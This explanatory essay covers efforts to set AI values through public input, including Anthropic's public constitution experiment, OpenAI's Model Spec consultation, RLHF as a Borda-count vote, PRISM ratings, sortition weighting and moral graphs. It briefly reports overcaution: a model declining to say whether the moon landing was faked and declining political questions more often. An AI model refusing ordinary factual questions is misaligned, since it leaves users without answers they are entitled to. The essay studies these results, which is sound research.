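The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly so that the company's training method would work without changes. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles.

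Participants agreed with one another more than one might expect. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. But people can agree on a broad principle and still disagree about what it requires, as with fairness in the 84 AI ethics documents that Gabriel discusses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the public constitution on these grounds. One of its principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which gives no guidance to a model that doesn't already know which qualities are good.

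The principles can also conflict. For example, the model must choose the response most likely to answer questions "without filter" under one principle and the least harmful response under another. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently, without weights, and left the model to resolve such conflicts. In hard cases, its response therefore still depends largely on its learned concept of human values.

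### Two constitutions compared

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. About half of the ideas overlap. The public put more emphasis on impartiality, as in "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It also asked for responses that suit people with disabilities. Anthropic's document did not specifically mention this need, so the fact that asking people brought it up is some evidence for the argument about knowledge.

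Other differences show the limits of asking people in only one country. Four of Anthropic's principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. One is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". The public constitution's principles include acceptance of people of different races and religions, but none mentions other countries or cultures. Americans writing rules for a chatbot may have had little reason to think of users abroad. Replacing Anthropic's constitution with the public's would have been more democratic, but it would have removed a protection for people who had no vote.

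### Does a different document produce a different model?

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds. Earlier studies of models' political lean had not made this kind of comparison. Both models had the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, a small Anthropic model from 2023.

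In constitutional training, an AI model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better follows a principle, and the trained model learns from those choices. Changing the document of principles had some effect in this experiment, though it might have had little, because an AI model has to interpret each principle.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
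| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. They work like chess ratings, so a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time. The 22-point lead was barely statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant.

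The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The publicly sourced model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, such as age, religion and nationality. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each document, so they can't tell which principle was responsible or how much the scores would vary between runs.

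The models also differed in which questions they declined to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly sourced model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the publicly sourced model declined political questions more often.

As a result, the publicly sourced model resembled the public less. On OpinionQA, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The process didn't fail, since Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't share their opinions. But the result does show that principles for a chatbot's conduct don't describe what people value. A person might want a doctor to keep quiet about religion while considering religion the most important thing in life. If a developer made the public constitution a more powerful system's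 goal, the system would have rules for polite and balanced conversation but little information about what makes people's lives go well.

Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives by about the same amount, so the choice between the two constitutions didn't explain the lean, at least for these models. The pretraining text or the human feedback may explain it, since both models shared them.

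### OpenAI's consultation

Anthropic asked people for general rules in its experiment, while OpenAI asked about particular answers in a consultation described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people took part in OpenAI's consultation, from 19 countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

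Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts for which people might reasonably want different responses from a chatbot. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best way to answer, and GPT-4o had written the fourth. Participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec.

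People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about what a model should be willing to say, particularly political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how often participants agreed with one another. Some of the model's agreement with participants may also come from its learned value concept rather than from the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. A different model applying the same document might have agreed with people more or less often.

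Researchers then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model suggested amendments, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show the participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

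Staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. Staff considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, including political messages targeted at individuals, and whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended.

These are good reasons not to adopt survey results automatically. Participants judged each response in isolation, so someone who approved of an erotic story might not have thought about children using the same product. But a company with a veto can also reject ideas because they are expensive or embarrassing, and outsiders can distinguish these rejections from well-founded ones only if the company publishes each rejected proposal with its reasons. OpenAI released the participants' responses, so other researchers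 can check what the participants asked for.

OpenAI still had the final say over its Model Spec in 2026. In March it wrote that anyone on its staff can propose changes and that people from many departments approve the final version. It credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but the public has no vote. Beltoft and colleagues describe Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of participation, which separates consulting people from giving them power over the decision. OpenAI's exercise and Anthropic's experiment were both consultations.

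A change to the document also takes time to affect behaviour. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the text and may never cover every situation. Alongside its March article, it released tests of how well models follow each section of the Spec, and it reports that newer models comply better. A small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

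### How training combines disagreement

Developers who train on people's ratings also have to combine conflicting views, though they may not realise they have chosen a way to do it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard preference learning, the step of RLHF that produces the reward model, follows a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks each answer by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and random pairing of the answers that raters compare, so the match is only approximate in practice.

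Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician, and 100 raters compare three answers: a harsh joke, a gentle joke and a refusal. Fifty-five like the harsh joke best, then the gentle joke, then the refusal. The other 45 like the gentle joke best, then the refusal, then the harsh joke. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against the harsh joke | Against the gentle joke | Against the refusal | Average |
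|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh joke | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Gentle joke | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The harsh joke wins under majority rule, because most raters prefer it to each alternative, but the gentle joke wins under the Borda count. A model trained to maximise the resulting reward would tell the gentle joke, and many people would think that a good compromise, since it is nobody's last choice.

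But the result depends on which answers the raters see. Without the refusal, which no one liked best, the raters would have compared only the two jokes, and the harsh one would have won 55 to 45. So whoever writes the candidate answers has some control over the outcome, even if the raters are a perfect sample of the public.

Raters can also gain by lying. If 36 of the 55 who like the harsh joke pretended to prefer the refusal to the gentle joke, the gentle joke's average would fall to 54.5% and the harsh joke would win with 55%. Anonymous crowd workers have little reason to do this, but campaigners might do it if they knew their ratings would shape a chatbot that millions of people use.

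The Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that including this information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction would rise by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without the information, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, even though enough comparisons will identify the Borda winner.

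Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which raters had used which standard. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined, a drop that revealed the hidden disagreement.

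The researchers then scored each answer by the pessimistic end of its range. With standard training, the reward model preferred the harmful reply to a trick prompt 25% of the time. One version of the new method cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Pessimistic scoring wouldn't necessarily help the students who need grants, because most users disliked information about grants and its pessimistic score would be low too.

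### Which people?

Who gives the ratings also affects the result. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the British and American populations. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and scored the responses from 1 to 100. Unlike most datasets of this kind, PRISM links each score to a profile of the person who gave it.

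Model rankings varied with the raters. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, with some models doing well on controversial subjects and badly on everyday requests. All participants spoke English, and many regions included few countries, so the results don't describe whole continents.

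Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans at random, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much other participants liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. When they drew 100 people from white participants only, average satisfaction with the chosen models was slightly higher across the whole American sample than with those picked by representative groups of 100, but it was lower among non-white participants.

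Even the most popular model among Americans would win only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen rivals. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but a single model for everyone will disappoint many of its users, however fairly they choose it. Participants also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated this 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides, while factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged above 85.

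Because PRISM records who gave each rating, researchers can reweight the ratings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the random selection with quotas that governments use to choose citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants who matched the US population on seven characteristics, including education, religion and ethnicity. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the panel's ratings alone. In a second version, they kept everyone's ratings but gave more weight to those from people more likely to be selected for such a panel.

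GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in the public constitution and judged which model's answers followed the principle best. Against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on all the ratings, the one trained on the panel won 61.8% of the time, and the reweighted version won only 52.0% of the time.

The difference between these two results is a reason to doubt that representativeness explains most of the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting has the same objective, on average, as training on many such panels, so if a more representative sample were the main cause, reweighting should have helped about as much. Repetition is another possible cause. The panel's ratings made up a tenth of the data, and all the models received the same number of training updates, so the panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-data model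 twice. The repetition may have made the panel model a better chatbot in general, which would help it on principles such as being friendly or clear. When the researchers retrained the panel model for fewer steps, the gaps shrank slightly but the ranking stayed the same. They tested only one panel, however, and a different draw might have done worse.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of PRISM, and the others were chosen because their age, education and other traits helped fill the quotas. Wightman and colleagues' European results suggest that a Kenyan graduate and an American one may disagree in many ways that such quotas don't capture.

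### Asking for reasons

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred, but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase the question in English. A second, longer response asks what the two words mean, and a rater preferred it. A program given only the choice might infer that people like detail, but the rater explained that the first response seemed dismissive. The Deep Value Benchmark tests for this problem, which a stated reason can resolve.

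Bell and colleagues used language models to turn raters' written reasons into principles, group similar ones and keep those that best predicted people's choices. They did something similar with PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave in general, because raters comparing ordinary answers seldom have reason to mention rare but serious dangers. They then combined five principles from each source into a constitution of ten. When 51 people compared it with ten principles inferred from choices alone, about 80% preferred it, both for their own use and for governing AI in the United States.

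This isn't yet evidence that reasons make principles more accurate, because the new constitution's advantage may have come from the PRISM descriptions. Half of the new constitution came from these descriptions, which the other one didn't use, and every response that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new one. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without seeing the whole list, they showed little preference for either constitution's principles and rated the new one's slightly lower for fairness.

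The two documents did lead to different behaviour. The researchers trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. By the researchers' own coding, 11% of the replies from the copy trained on the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other. The two copies scored almost the same on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and social bias, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the difference.

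Klingefjord and colleagues went further and had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about their values. The participants were chosen to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 asked them how a chatbot should respond in one of three situations, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan like "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a card describing the value behind their choices, which might be, for example, that the chatbot should help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, which they could edit until they were satisfied.

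The researchers then studied which values people considered wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

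This method can give weight to experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by vote count. This result is promising, though it concerns one value in one situation. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, even if others had judged a different one wiser.

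Satisfaction is better evidence of legitimacy than of accuracy, and GPT-4's role makes accuracy hard to judge. GPT-4 wrote the cards, proposed which values to compare and wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A persuasive writer might have won agreement for the opposite change. Researchers could check this by showing half the participants a story in which someone moves from value A to value B, and the other half an equally well-written story about the reverse change. If most people in both halves said the character had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than people's values.

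The process took a median of 15 minutes and involved no discussion between participants. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so nobody knows how that training would affect the model's behaviour. They expect the method to reveal agreement beneath political slogans, and for these questions it often did. They left a comparison out of the graph when the method found a conflict it couldn't resolve, which happened in about 4% of cases.

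### Keeping disagreement on the record

Beltoft and colleagues would write such conflicts into the constitution. They propose national AI models developed in the public interest, with Denmark as the example. A committee would deliberate on citizens' proposals and give each provision one of three labels. A provision is *settled* if the committee converges on it. It is *contested* if people still disagree after informed discussion, the disagreement is about values rather than facts, and it divides identifiable groups rather than individuals. It is *underdetermined* if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between countries.

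A contested provision would have a main text and at least one minority text of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. The same people would draft all the versions, since a minority text drafted by others might be worse written and easier to dismiss. At a later review, a minority text could become the main one. The record would also show whether the same group kept ending up in the minority, which a constitution containing only the winning texts would hide.

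In the joke example, the constitution could record that 55 raters wanted the harsh joke and 45 objected to it, instead of presenting the gentle joke as what everybody wanted. The model would still have to reply to the user, and Beltoft and colleagues leave developers to decide how. Developers might have the model describe both positions, follow the main text unless a particular organisation has adopted the minority position, or refer the decision to a person. The first two options resemble kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues define, and are just as hard to apply when a system has to act.

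Requiring a disagreement to divide groups also leaves some people out. Someone with an unusual objection, or whose group has not organised, could not get a minority text. Polis's consensus score has a similar gap, because it protects clusters of opinion but not scattered objectors.

An open process could also attract people who want to sabotage it. In a computer simulation, the proposed process remained stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as at least 75% of the committee's members had good intentions. This suggests that a mostly honest committee can filter out bad proposals, but the simulation assumes that such a committee is already in place. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that somebody has to choose the first participants and rules before any participatory process exists to authorise the choice.

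### Does participation improve the concept?

None of these projects shows that asking the public gives a model a more accurate concept of what people value. The public constitution changed a model's behavior, but a model can become more polite or less biased without learning anything new about people. Participants in the moral graph project felt fairly treated, but people can feel represented by principles that a good model would have predicted without asking them.

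To test for an improvement, researchers could train copies of one current model on constitutions of similar length and detail from four sources. A company would write the first. A sample of the public would vote on the second after a short online exercise like Anthropic's. A similar sample would write the third after several weekends of discussion, with examples of how a model would behave under each draft. A language model would write the fourth by predicting what the public would write, before the researchers published the public's constitutions, so that it couldn't copy them.

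Researchers should repeat the online exercise with a second, independent sample. If the two publicly written constitutions produced models that differed from each other as much as from the company's model, the differences would mostly be due to chance.

The researchers would then recruit new people from several countries, including some where nobody had helped write the principles. These people would judge unfamiliar cases after learning about the likely consequences and hearing from those affected. Each copy of the model would judge the same cases and predict what share of each group would approve. Separate results for each group would show whether the average improved while results got worse for disabled people, religious minorities or users abroad. The copies should also choose the best of many thousands of plans, to test whether the principles still work under optimisation.

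If the copies trained on the public's principles forecast the new people's judgments better than the copy trained on predicted principles, public participation would have supplied information the model lacked. If their forecasts were no better but their own verdicts were closer to those judgments, participation would have improved which values the model acts on, but not how accurately it represents what people value. If the copy trained on predicted principles did just as well on both measures, developers would learn nothing about people's values by asking, although people might still reasonably insist on being asked.
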